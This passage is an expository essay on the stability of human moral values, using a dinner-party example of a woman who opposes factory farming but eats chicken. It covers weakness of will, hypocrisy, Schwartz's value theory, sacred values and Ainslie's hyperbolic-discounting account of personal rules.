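# The stability of human moral values: competing influences, hypocrisy and reflection

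## What it means to hold a moral value and to break it

A moral value is a general standard, such as honesty or fairness, that a person uses to judge and guide conduct across many situations. Most people say they hold several moral values, sometimes break them under temptation or pressure, and often profess them just as firmly afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, whose Socrates denied that anyone knowingly chooses the worse course, and psychologists have studied it with surveys and experiments. They disagree about whether people have lasting values that they sometimes fail to follow, have values that shift with the influences on them, or talk about values mostly to look good.

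Suppose Ruth believes that factory farming is wrong and tells her friends so. At dinner on Friday, she eats roast chicken that almost certainly came from a factory farm.

Many people resemble Ruth. Sentience Institute's *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017) reports a survey of 1,094 US adults in which 49 per cent of those with an opinion supported a ban on factory farming. Yet only around 1 per cent of Americans appear to be vegetarian, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a later study that questioned what such polls measure. Psychologists use the term "meat paradox" for the wider puzzle that people care about animals and also eat them.

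### Values and judgments about cases

Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals, serve as standards and apply beyond any one action or setting. This breadth distinguishes them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work or in school, in sport, business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers. Schwartz's list of ten values includes some that are not specifically moral, such as power, achievement and hedonism, but his account of how values fit together also applies to moral ones. People rank their values, and because almost any act bears on several of them, the trade-off among them guides what people do. People seldom notice this trade-off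 in everyday decisions unless two values they cherish conflict.

A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular act or case. Ruth's value is something like "do not make animals suffer without good reason". Her condemnation of factory farming is a judgment based on that value. She may never have made the further judgment that she ought to refuse this chicken. She may think that farmers and legislators are at fault, or that one chicken makes no difference. Many respondents to the Sentience Institute poll seem to have made a similar distinction, because 97 per cent agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with support for a ban, but it is consistent with objecting to the industry while having no rule against eating meat oneself.

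Suppose Ruth has also told her friends that people ought not to eat such meat. This is now a professed value, meaning one she states or claims, whether or not it guides what she does. Her dinner is then a case of value-breaking, which means acting against a value one professes, for whatever reason. At least five explanations fit what the other guests see.

### Five explanations of the same meal

Ruth may have eaten the chicken while thinking that she should not. This would be weakness of will, or akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment of what is best while still holding that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's influential 1970 definition, in which the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Ruth would not meet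 this definition if she mistook the chicken for tofu, because she would not have eaten meat intentionally, or if she had already decided that the meal was fine, because she would not have been acting against her judgment. Weakness of will also does not require a loss of self-control. In J. L. Austin's example, a man at a college dinner calmly takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert that has one portion per guest.

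Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution, which is an intention that a person forms in order to resist a temptation she expects. On this definition, Ruth would be weak-willed only if she had resolved beforehand to refuse the meat, and she could be weak-willed even if she now thinks that eating it is fine. Holton thought this was what ordinary speakers mean by the phrase, though Stroud and Svirsky report in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that he later became less sure. The older definition suits a study of values better because it concerns what a person judges best, whereas people make resolutions about all sorts of things, such as running five miles.

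Hypocrisy is harder to define. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* argues that a hypocrite has an inconsistent pair of attitudes or actions that expresses what she values or claims to value. Ruth has such a pair because she believes that people ought not to eat factory-farmed meat but eats it. So does someone who judges other people's excuses harshly and her own mildly. The pair must also reflect badly on the person by manifesting pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality, or at least an attitude typical of one of these vices. In each of these vices, the person represents herself as better than she is.

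Without that condition, the paper could not distinguish hypocrisy from weakness, as its main example shows. Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher, condemned homosexual sex from the pulpit and secretly had sex with a man. In one imagined version of the story, he condemns sincerely, lapses once, feels tremendous guilt, tells his congregation, resigns and stops condemning. In that version he is weak but not a hypocrite. In another version, he feels guilty after each lapse but puts the guilt out of mind, because dwelling on it would spoil his picture of himself as a pious man, and he goes on blaming others. Two other philosophers, Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, argue that hypocrites differ from weak people in having an unfair disposition to blame others and not themselves. Haggard does blame himself in the second version, so by their test he would not be a hypocrite. The paper argues that he still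 seems to be one, because he demands that other people take responsibility for their conduct but takes none for his own.

According to the paper, words like "ought" and "wrong" are general, so anyone who thinks an act wrong for one person is committed to thinking it wrong for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, herself included. On this view, blaming someone else for what one does oneself in such circumstances is inconsistent, even though "you ought not" does not mention the speaker.

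Psychologists often use a simpler definition, on which hypocrisy is the failure to follow one's own expressed moral rules. Experimenters can apply it using only a record of what people said and did, but it counts the penitent preacher as a hypocrite. Studies cited in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* suggest that ordinary usage falls somewhere between the two definitions. Barden and colleagues found that people were much more willing to call someone a hypocrite for stating a rule and then breaking it than for breaking it and then stating it, apparently because someone who states the rule afterwards may have had a change of heart. But Alicke and colleagues found that people frequently saw an unmarried woman as a hypocrite for having premarital sex while thinking it wrong, even though she freely admitted it.

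Hypocrisy is breaking a value while presenting oneself as someone who lives by it, or while blaming others for the same breach. This definition doesn't need a list of vices, and it excludes people who simply regret their failure. Ruth is a hypocrite if she eats the chicken and reproaches another guest for eating it too, but if she eats it and says that she really shouldn't, she is probably just weak-willed.

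Or Ruth may have changed her mind since she last spoke to her friends. Her meal then conflicts with what she told them, but she has not acted against any judgment she still holds. However, an honest change of mind looks much like a convenient one. The hypocrisy paper gives the example of Polly, a new geology graduate who calls work for oil companies deeply immoral, hears that the starting salary is 500,000 dollars, and a few weeks later has a job with BP. She explains that the climate science turned out to be murkier than she had thought. Perhaps the salary led her to read more and the reading persuaded her, or perhaps she was persuaded by the salary alone. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* explains that people can similarly ease the conflict between caring for animals and eating them by crediting food animals with less of a mind. If Ruth doubts that chickens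 suffer, but mainly when she wants to eat one, it would be generous to say she has changed her mind. The philosopher Alison McIntyre even argues that someone who knowingly acts against her judgment is typically more rational than someone who talks herself out of it.

Ruth may also have eaten the chicken out of ignorance, assuming that it came from a humane farm and never checking. People in the Sentience Institute poll said that they usually buy humane products, but the institute estimates that more than 99 per cent of US chickens raised for meat live on factory farms, so many buyers must be wrong. If a person could easily have found out, her ignorance is culpable, but that does not by itself make her a hypocrite. The hypocrisy paper gives the example of Fritz, who condemns parents for gambling with large sums and then sends 25,000 dollars to a "prince" who has emailed him. Fritz is foolish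 but sincere, because he does not think that lending to a prince is a gamble. If Ruth avoids reading the label because she suspects what is on it, however, her ignorance is wilful, and wilful ignorance can do a lot to help sustain hypocrisy.

Finally, Ruth may have had a good reason. Her grandmother may have spent the day cooking, and Ruth may judge that tonight kindness to her grandmother outweighs the objection to the meat. She then breaks a value she professes, but her will is not weak, because she does what she judges best. Schwartz treats this as normal, because people cannot serve competing values in a single act and so serve them in different acts, at different times and in different settings. Alicke and colleagues found that people were less often called hypocrites when they broke with their convictions for prosocial motives, such as avoiding conflict with relatives. Such exceptions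 are easy to abuse, and Ruth is being partial if she would not allow somebody else the same exception at a similar dinner.

### Why one observation does not settle what she values

Ruth may really hold the value she breaks by eating the meal. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare took a stricter view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person who can do what she says she ought to do, but doesn't, does not genuinely judge that she ought to do it. When she says "I ought", she means only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. Some people do pay lip service in this way, but as a general rule Hare's view rules out weakness of will by definition. It also fits badly with cases like Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells his friend that he thinks it would be best to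 abstain, and that he is drinking anyway. Nothing in the story suggests that he is lying or confused.

We can't safely take Ruth's word for it either. *Akrasia and Irrationality* points out that people who sincerely agree with a statement about what is best may be deceiving themselves, may be confused, or may change their minds. Sometimes they have not understood the question. In a 2018 survey, Norwood and Murray told people who had just agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses what a slaughterhouse is and that they could not eat meat without one. Of these people, 27 per cent admitted they had not been aware of this.

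More observations help, and different ones bear on different explanations.

| Explanation of the meal | What else one would hope to see |
|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Ruth admits the lapse, regrets it and tries to prevent the next one |
| Hypocrisy | She goes on posing as someone who avoids such meat, or blames others for eating it |
| Change of mind | She stops condemning factory farming, including when no meal is at stake |
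| Culpable ignorance | She stops eating the meat once she learns where it came from |
| Justified exception | She refuses the meat when nothing important competes, and excuses others in her position |

None of these signs is conclusive. Regret is evidence of weakness, but the Haggard who went on blaming others felt regret too. There may also be no single "real" value to find. The hypocrisy paper distinguishes a commitment, which is a judgment that something is good or required together with some motivation to act on it, from a care, which is a disposition to respond emotionally to how something fares. The two can conflict, as when Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but fails to do it. His judgment is based on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out his affection for Jim. To name one real value for Huck, we would have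 to choose between what he believes and what he feels, and his conduct that day doesn't show which to choose.

Meat-eaters may be in a similar but milder position. According to *Disentangling the meat paradox*, many people view meat positively for its taste, nutrition and traditions, and also negatively for animal suffering, health risks and environmental damage. The review distinguishes this ambivalence from dissonance, the discomfort that psychologists associate with inconsistency between people's beliefs and actions. If Ruth is ambivalent, her speech to her friends and her second helping could both be sincere.

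### Three senses of stability

Ruth's values can be stable in three senses. They are stable over time if she gives the same answer when someone asks her again next year. They are stable under pressure if she acts on them when she is hungry and the host is watching. They are stable under reflection if she would keep them after examining her values with more information, time and consistency, and revising them accordingly.

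A value can be stable in one of these senses and not in the others. Ruth could tell pollsters for thirty years that factory farming is wrong while eating its products every week. She could instead always refuse meat because of a family rule that she has never examined and would drop after an afternoon's thought. Or she could waver in what she says and eats but come back to the same conclusion whenever she thinks the matter through.

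Polling on slaughterhouses gives a rough idea of how much these senses of holding a value can differ. In several US surveys between 2017 and 2021, about 39 to 43 per cent of respondents supported a ban. In 2022 Rethink Priorities asked 700 Americans about such a ban, giving them a short argument for it and a short argument against. Support was 20.4 per cent, and 7.9 per cent in a group who also had to explain their reasons. A larger survey of 2,698 people, which also included arguments and asked for explanations, found 15.7 per cent support. The effect of asking for reasons is uncertain, because the margins of error in the smaller study overlap (11.0 to 34.7 per cent and 4.3 to 14.0 per cent). The gap between these results and the older polls is much larger, though the samples and the wording also differed. Different people answered each time, so the figures cannot show that any individual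 changed their mind, and reading two short arguments involves very little reflection. But the results suggest that public support for a policy can stay at a similar level for years without the public having considered the case against it.

### Three positions

According to the stable-values view, people have lasting values but sometimes fail to act on them because of ignorance, weakness or pressure. On this view, Ruth does hold that such meat is wrong, and on Friday she failed to live up to that value.

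On the compromise view, a person's values are the current compromise among competing motives and influences. That compromise produces both what Ruth tells her friends and how she behaves at dinner, and either may change when the influences on her change.

The appearance view is that people profess values mainly to look moral, to others and to themselves. On this view, Ruth condemns factory farming because doing so makes her look good, and she will give up the chicken only when eating it would spoil that impression.

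## The view that people have stable values and sometimes fail them

On the stable-values view, Ruth can eat the chicken on Friday and still be as opposed to factory farming as she was on Thursday. Defenders of this view have to explain what a lasting value is and how a person can act against one they hold. They also need evidence that at least some people keep to their values when doing so requires a sacrifice.

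### A connected system of values

Schwartz's theory is probably the best psychological account of what stable values might be. It treats values as general goals that people rank by importance. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from what people need biologically, what they need to interact with one another, and what groups need to survive. He arranges the ten in a circle, which is divided into four groups. Achievement sits beside power because seeking personal success tends to go well with seeking authority over others, and across from benevolence because it tends to get in the way of helping them.

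| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

Hedonism, the tenth value, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement. Ruth's objection to factory farming probably belongs under universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature. Her enjoyment of roast chicken is hedonism, and eating what the host has cooked is partly conformity. Schwartz thinks a value affects what people do when it is both important to them and relevant to the situation, so Ruth could behave differently at home and at a dinner party without her values changing.

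Studies in 67 nations have found this structure. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought the list might have missed, but none of these formed an eleventh type. These results show how the importance people give one value relates to the importance they give others. They do not show that a person's ranking stays the same for long, which would require surveys that follow the same people for years.

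The circle also predicts that when one value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours should too, while the opposite values should become less important and those a quarter of the way round should not change. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this on 175 students at Cardiff University, and excluded nine who became suspicious. Each student ranked 16 values. Most then saw a made-up average ranking for Cardiff students in which the top four values were all of one kind, such as loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace. They also had to explain in writing why students cared so much about these four. A control group memorised technical terms instead. Finally, everyone ranked a different set of 16 values.

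Students who had seen self-transcendence values at the top ranked new values of that kind an average of 2.34 places higher than they had ranked the old ones, and self-enhancement values 2.60 places lower. In the control group, the two kinds of values fell by 0.06 and 0.25 places respectively. Openness and conservation values did not move significantly more than in the control group. The same pattern appeared when the made-up ranking favoured any of the other three groups of values. The losses fell mainly on the opposite values, which the ranking format doesn't explain, since it only requires that some values fall when others rise. Nor can the students simply have copied the made-up rankings, because those put the opposite values about as low as the unrelated ones.

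This is good evidence that values form a system. It fits less well with the claim that they are stable, because the students rearranged their values after reading a false report about their peers. They gave their final rankings in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the new order lasted.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in four studies that followed people over time. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. People who had been through more life-changing events changed more. To explain the pattern, they describe an employee whose boss asks her to do something objectionable. If she has recently come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, she will feel torn whenever this happens, and is likely to give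 up one of the two in the long run. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* reports that children's and adolescents' values changed more if those values had initially fitted the usual structure poorly. Proponents of the stable-values view can take this as a reason to expect stability, since people whose values fit together have fewer conflicts that would push them to revise those values.

The theory also depends on values affecting behaviour. Another of the Cardiff experiments primed people with achievement values, bringing the values to mind without drawing attention to them. This made people more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter. Priming them with benevolence values had the opposite effects. Some well-known priming results have failed to replicate, so a single experiment is limited evidence. However, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) pooled 351 priming studies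 of various kinds and found a moderate average effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

People can also hold a value but be slow to see when it applies. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) had participants think about a typical example of equality, an atypical one, or the value itself, and then divide points between groups. Those who had thought about a typical example divided the points more equally than the others. If Ruth thinks of cruelty to animals mainly as something people do to dogs, she may not think of it when she eats chicken.

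### How people act against their own judgment

But Ruth may eat the chicken even though she is fully aware that her value applies. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this is impossible. He says that people who choose the worse course have misjudged it, because an immediate pleasure seems larger than it is, as nearby objects do. On this account, Ruth still holds her value but overestimates the pleasure of eating the chicken.

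Aristotle thought that Socrates's view plainly contradicted how people seem to behave, but he kept part of the explanation. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people in the grip of appetite have knowledge in the way a sleeping or drunk person does. A drunk man can recite verses about virtue without acting on them. Aristotle also distinguishes the akratic person from the self-indulgent one, who pursues pleasure because he thinks he should. The self-indulgent person has no regrets and is hard to cure, while the akratic person regrets what he did and can improve. Aristotle compares the akratic person to a city that has good laws and doesn't use them. The stable-values view says something similar about Ruth.

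But it does not fit people who are clear-headed at the time, like the man who calmly took two portions of ice cream. Davidson wanted to explain how they could act as they do without contradicting themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, he began with two principles:

- If a person judges that one act would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
- If she wants to do it more, and believes that she is free to do either, then she will do it if she intentionally does either.

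Together these principles seem to rule out weakness of will. Davidson's solution was to distinguish a judgment relative to a set of reasons, such as "in the light of everything relevant, refusing the chicken is better than eating it", from the unconditional judgment "refusing the chicken is better than eating it". The two principles apply only to the unconditional judgment, which the weak-willed person never makes. Similarly, a detective can grant that all the evidence he has seen points to one suspect without concluding that the suspect did it. If Ruth makes only the first judgment, she does not contradict herself. According to Davidson, she is still irrational, because she breaks the principle that one should do what one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

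Most philosophers since Davidson have thought that this leaves out some ordinary cases. Bratman's Sam, who drinks while telling his friend that it would be best to abstain, doesn't seem to have stopped short of any conclusion. Alfred Mele explains such cases by saying that the strength of a desire can be out of line with how highly the person rates its object. Rewards that seem close, for example, can move people more than they would think justified on reflection. The usual worry is that if Ruth's appetite is strong enough to override her judgment, it is hard to say that she ate freely rather than under compulsion. This is a real difficulty for explaining addiction, but it seems less serious for dinner parties, where a guest who wants the food in front of her too much could usually still stop eating.

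Holton's account, on which weak-willed people give up their resolutions too easily, is more useful for following someone over time. If Ruth resolves on Thursday to refuse meat at Friday's dinner and then eats it, she may still think she ought to have refused, or she may have dropped that judgment along with the resolution. Her value has clearly lasted only in the first case. Giving up a resolution can also be sensible. Holton's example is someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and who would do better to drink. Holton and May (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, discuss surveys that Mele used to argue that people apply "weakness of will" both to acting against one's judgment and to abandoning one's intentions. Which use is correct hardly matters for the stable-values view, because people can fail a lasting value in either way.

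### Which desires are a person's own

This view assumes that Ruth's concern for animals is one of her values and that her appetite only interferes with it. But both are desires, and her appetite was the stronger one on Friday.

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt argued that having desires about one's own desires sets persons apart. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains that, on this view, people value the objects of the desires they endorse at the higher level. If Ruth wants her concern for animals to decide what she eats, that concern is one of her values, even on nights when she acts on her appetite.

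Gary Watson objected that desires about desires are still just desires, and asked what gives them "any special relation to 'oneself'" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). If each needs the backing of a still higher desire, the series never ends, and it seems arbitrary for a person to end it by simply committing to one of them. Frankfurt conceded that his notion of a decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles focus more on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes. This makes the account more plausible, but it also means that ambivalent people, as many meat-eaters seem to be, may not have a settled value to fail.

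*Desires and Beliefs* also objects that the account does not easily extend to beliefs, which people can also identify with to varying degrees. This matters here because Schwartz treats values as a kind of belief.

People can endorse the wrong desire, too. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to do a PhD in chemistry and who discounts her growing restlessness and sadness whenever she reconsiders. If she quits on impulse, she acts against the desire she endorses but in line with many more of her beliefs and desires, so it would be odd to say that she has simply failed her values. A person's endorsement of a desire is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of what she values.

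### Values that people refuse to trade

If people have lasting values, they will probably refuse at least some offers to give them up. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as too important to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

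In an experiment reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needed. In another version, he could save only one of two sick boys. Participants thought better of him if he took a long time to choose between the boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between a boy and the money, even if he saved the boy. They seem to have objected to his weighing a boy's life against money at all. However, the administrator was imaginary, and participants gave up nothing themselves by judging him strictly.

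For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Participants read about hypothetical peace deals in which their side gave up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some deals added a material benefit, such as a large amount of aid. In others, the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred. Among participants who thought no benefit could justify the concession, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the other side's symbolic sacrifice reduced opposition.

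If these participants had been holding out for a better offer, getting one should have made them less hostile. The result is therefore strong evidence that not all such refusals are bargaining. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a real offer, because nobody in the study turned down actual money. Some may also have been angry at being offered a bribe, and they could have felt that way even while privately wavering.

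Other sacred values give way fairly easily. Baron and Leshner, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), studied people who said certain things should never be traded off, whatever the benefit. Many backed down after the experimenters asked them to think of counterexamples, and they accepted some trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely. Tetlock similarly found that some opponents of a market in human organs softened when he told them it was the only way to save certain lives and that the poor would get help buying organs. This information made the trade one between two sacred values, rather than between bodies and money.

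These results are compatible with the view that people have stable values, as long as those values don't have to be absolute. Someone who would let a forest be cut down to save a thousand lives may still care about forests. But the results suggest that people often exaggerate when they say "never", and that how firmly they hold to a value can depend on how someone else describes the choice.

### People who kept to their values at great cost

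The best examples of firm values come from people's lives. For *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans who had shown long-term moral commitment, many through decades of work against poverty or for civil rights. They tended not to describe their work as a sacrifice, and often said they had never felt they had a choice. They mostly saw little difference between what they wanted for themselves and what they thought was right. In Frankfurt's terms, they seem to have been unusually wholehearted. Their scores on a standard test of moral reasoning varied widely, so skill in moral argument probably wasn't what kept them going.

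Unlike Colby and Damon, Samuel and Pearl Oliner had a comparison group. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), they interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 comparable people who had not. The rescuers more often said they had been raised to care for people of every kind, and they felt responsible for a wider range of people. They risked their lives, usually in secret and often for months or years, so it is hard to believe they were mainly trying to impress anyone.

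The evidence about why the rescuers helped is weaker. The interviews took place some forty years later, and people who know they once acted heroically may remember their upbringing in a way that fits. Many rescuers also became involved only when somebody asked them for help, and some of those who did not help might have done so if asked. Both books cover people chosen because they had held firm, so they show that lasting values can guide conduct under extreme pressure, but not how common this is. Experiments on obedience suggest that many people give way under much less pressure.

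### Guilt, concealment and excuses

How people behave after failing their values also provides evidence for the view. People who feel guilty about lying think they have fallen short of a standard, and people who make excuses do something similar. In "A Plea for Excuses", Austin distinguishes excusing an act, which means admitting that it was bad but denying full responsibility, from justifying it, which means denying that it was bad. If Ruth excuses eating chicken by saying "I was starving and there was nothing else", she seems to admit that eating it was bad. If she did not have the value, she could say that she likes chicken.

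Guilt supports this view better than concealment or excuses do. A person may hide what she did, or make excuses to her friends, only because she knows what they value. Private guilt over something nobody else will discover is harder to explain this way. It still doesn't show how much the person cares, since people can feel guilty about something every week and go on doing it.

One objection to the stable-values view is that it can explain any behaviour. If Ruth refuses the chicken, she is acting on her value, and if she eats it, she has the value but is weak. If every breach counts as weakness, no behaviour could show that someone lacks a value she professes. Davidson admitted of weak-willed actions that "there is no proving such actions exist", although he was certain that they do.

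Defenders of the stable-values view can reply that a breach alone is not evidence of weakness. Calling Ruth weak-willed also implies that she judged at the time that she should refuse, and that judgment should show in other ways, such as regret or an effort to avoid the next lapse. Edmund Henden similarly observes that many addicts try so hard to abstain that the same effort would be enough for most people to succeed in comparable endeavours. This effort is evidence of what they want, whether or not they succeed. If Ruth makes no effort, feels no regret and eats the chicken even when there is an equally good alternative, defenders of the view should conclude that she does not hold the value, or holds it only very weakly.

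This objection is a bigger problem for Hare's opposing view, because he can respond to any apparent case of weakness by saying that the person was unable to act or was not sincere.

### What the view predicts

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that if values structure people's moral judgments in a stable way, people should at least give the same verdict when they judge exactly the same case twice. Someone who condemns lying because she values honesty should condemn it whether the person deceived is a friend, a colleague or a stranger. Changing her mind is consistent with the view if she has learned something or heard a good argument, but frequent changes for no reason, especially within days or weeks, would count against it.

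Most people seem to expect this kind of consistency from one another in moral matters, though not in choices like ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. In research that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite, people saw leaders who abandoned a moral stance as hypocritical and ineffective.

The view also predicts that people will break their values more often when the temptation is close, the pressure is strong or they have not noticed that a value applies, and less often when someone removes these obstacles. The view would have a problem if people broke their values just as often when keeping them was easy.

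If people have stable values and sometimes fail them, they should usually still hold a value after acting against it. They should feel some guilt and be more inclined to make amends than to decide that the act was fine. If they regularly lower their standards to match what they have just done, their values are less stable than this view claims.

Finally, if people have stable values, those who think carefully about their values should mostly keep them and act more consistently with them. Ruth might decide that eggs are acceptable and chicken is not, or that she should worry more about fish. But if an afternoon's reflection could just as easily convince her that animals don't matter, it would be hard to argue that she had a stable value.

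## The view that values are compromises among competing influences

On the compromise view, Ruth's concern for animals competes with her appetite, her wish to please the host and her wish to think well of herself. This easily explains why she ate the chicken. But if her values rest only on conflicting motives, it is harder to explain why she refuses chicken on other evenings, or why she has condemned factory farming for years.

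Some defenders of the view answer that competing motives can settle into a kind of bargain, which lasts because breaking it would have bad consequences. Others compare a value to a ball in a hollow, which rolls back after a small push but not after a hard enough one.

### How preferences reverse when a reward is close

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has worked out the bargaining account in the most detail. It starts from how people value things they have to wait for. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses this formula:

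V = A / (1 + kD)

A is what a reward would be worth if received immediately, D is the delay, k is how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to her now.

Suppose that Ruth goes to the same dinner every Friday and that her discount rate, k, is 1 per day. Eating the chicken is worth 60 units to her when she eats it, and waking up on Saturday with a clear conscience is worth 100. At the table, the chicken is worth 60 and the clear conscience 100/2, or 50, so she eats. On the Sunday before, five days ahead, the chicken is worth 60/6, or 10, and the clear conscience 100/7, or 14.3, so she sincerely intends to refuse. Her preference switches half a day before dinner, though she has learned nothing new.

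Economists have traditionally assumed that people discount exponentially, so that each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's remaining value. If that fraction is a half, the two formulas give the same value for a reward one day away, but the exponential formula does not predict the reversal.

| When Ruth compares them | Hyperbolic: chicken | Hyperbolic: conscience | Exponential: chicken | Exponential: conscience |
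|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the table | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Five days before | 10 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

With exponential discounting, moving the dinner five days away divides both values by 32, so the chicken stays ahead by 6 to 5. A more patient person, who loses only 30 per cent of the value per day, would put the clear conscience ahead by 70 to 60 at the table and by the same ratio on Sunday. Neither would change her mind just because dinner was getting closer. With hyperbolic discounting, the extra day's wait for Saturday matters less when both rewards are far off. That day halves the value of the clear conscience at the table but reduces it by only a seventh on Sunday.

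Experimenters have found reversals of this kind in people and pigeons, and Ainslie reports that hyperbolic curves generally fit people's choices better than exponential ones. People also seem to expect their own reversals. Some buy tempting food in small packets even though larger ones are better value. Laboratory animals will peck a key just to avoid a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker, modelled on the writer John Cheever, who often makes plans in the morning that he will frustrate in the afternoon.

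Many economists prefer David Laibson's formula, which keeps exponential discounting but gives extra weight to whatever is available immediately. It also produces preference reversals and matches the common experience of being overcome by an appetite. Ainslie objects that people reverse their preferences even when nothing is available immediately. In one study, people who preferred 50 dollars in one year to 100 dollars in three years often did not prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 dollars in six. He also points out that procrastination is a clear example of impulsiveness, yet people rarely put off a tax return because of strong emotion.

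### How a personal rule works

Ruth could deal with her reversals by staying at home on Fridays. But people sometimes resist temptation while it is right in front of them, which a theory in which the nearest reward always wins cannot explain. Ainslie thinks they do it by following personal rules, which change what they think is at stake.

Suppose Ruth comes to believe that whatever she does this Friday, she will also do on the next six. She is now choosing between seven chicken dinners and seven clear consciences:

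- Seven dinners: 60 + 7.5 + 4 + 2.7 + 2.1 + 1.7 + 1.4 = 79.4
- Seven refusals: 50 + 11.1 + 6.3 + 4.3 + 3.3 + 2.7 + 2.3 = 80.0

She narrowly refuses. With five further Fridays at stake instead of six, she would eat the chicken, by 78.0 to 77.7. The rule gives her no new motive, but it adds up the advantages she already saw in refusing on each later Friday, which together outweigh the 10 units she loses by refusing tonight. The rule would not help someone who discounts exponentially at a half per day, because she prefers the chicken by 6 to 5 every week and therefore also in total.

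Ainslie acknowledges an obvious problem. On Friday evening, Ruth would most like to eat tonight and refuse on the other six Fridays, a plan worth 90. The rule helps her only if she doubts she would carry out this plan. If she made the same plan last Friday, she has good reason to doubt it.

Ainslie compares Ruth's position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but everyone does better in the long run if nobody cheats. The players are Ruth on successive Fridays. Next week's Ruth cannot punish tonight's Ruth for eating the chicken, but she can lose confidence that the rule will last, and then she has less reason to keep to it. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink because it would make her less confident of staying sober, and without that confidence she has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

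On this account, temptation depends a lot on whether a person can find an exception. An alcoholic may think that drinking on New Year's Eve would not affect the rest of the year, but the same could be true of her birthday, somebody else's birthday, or Saturdays. Ainslie argues that rules hold better when there is a clear line between keeping and breaking them, such as the line between some alcohol and none. He notes that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters, who have to eat something, lose weight for the long term. The comparison is suggestive, but bodies also resist weight loss in ways unrelated to rules.

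If he is right, many moral values are like diets. "Do not make animals suffer without good reason" is a more sensible standard than "never eat meat", but it leaves Ruth much more room to argue about whether a particular dinner is acceptable.

Some experiments suggest that combining choices makes people more patient. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a series of five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Many more students took the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once than when they expected to make each one separately. The result was the same with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on culture or sophisticated reasoning.

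However, the experimenters did the combining in these studies. Ainslie's theory requires that people do it themselves, by treating today's choice as a precedent, and he relies partly on thought experiments to support this. He also says researchers have studied this prediction the least.

It is also unclear how well the theory carries over to morality. Money and sugar water go to the one who waits for them, but if Ruth refuses the chicken, the benefit goes mainly to chickens. The theory can explain her restraint only if she also gets something out of it, such as a clear conscience, her friends' trust, or a view of herself as someone who does not eat such meat. Ainslie does think that people experience their strongest commitments as traits of character, as in "I am not the kind of person who cheats a friend". But some people keep their word even when it brings them no satisfaction, and the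 theory explains their behavior less well.

### People as collections of parts

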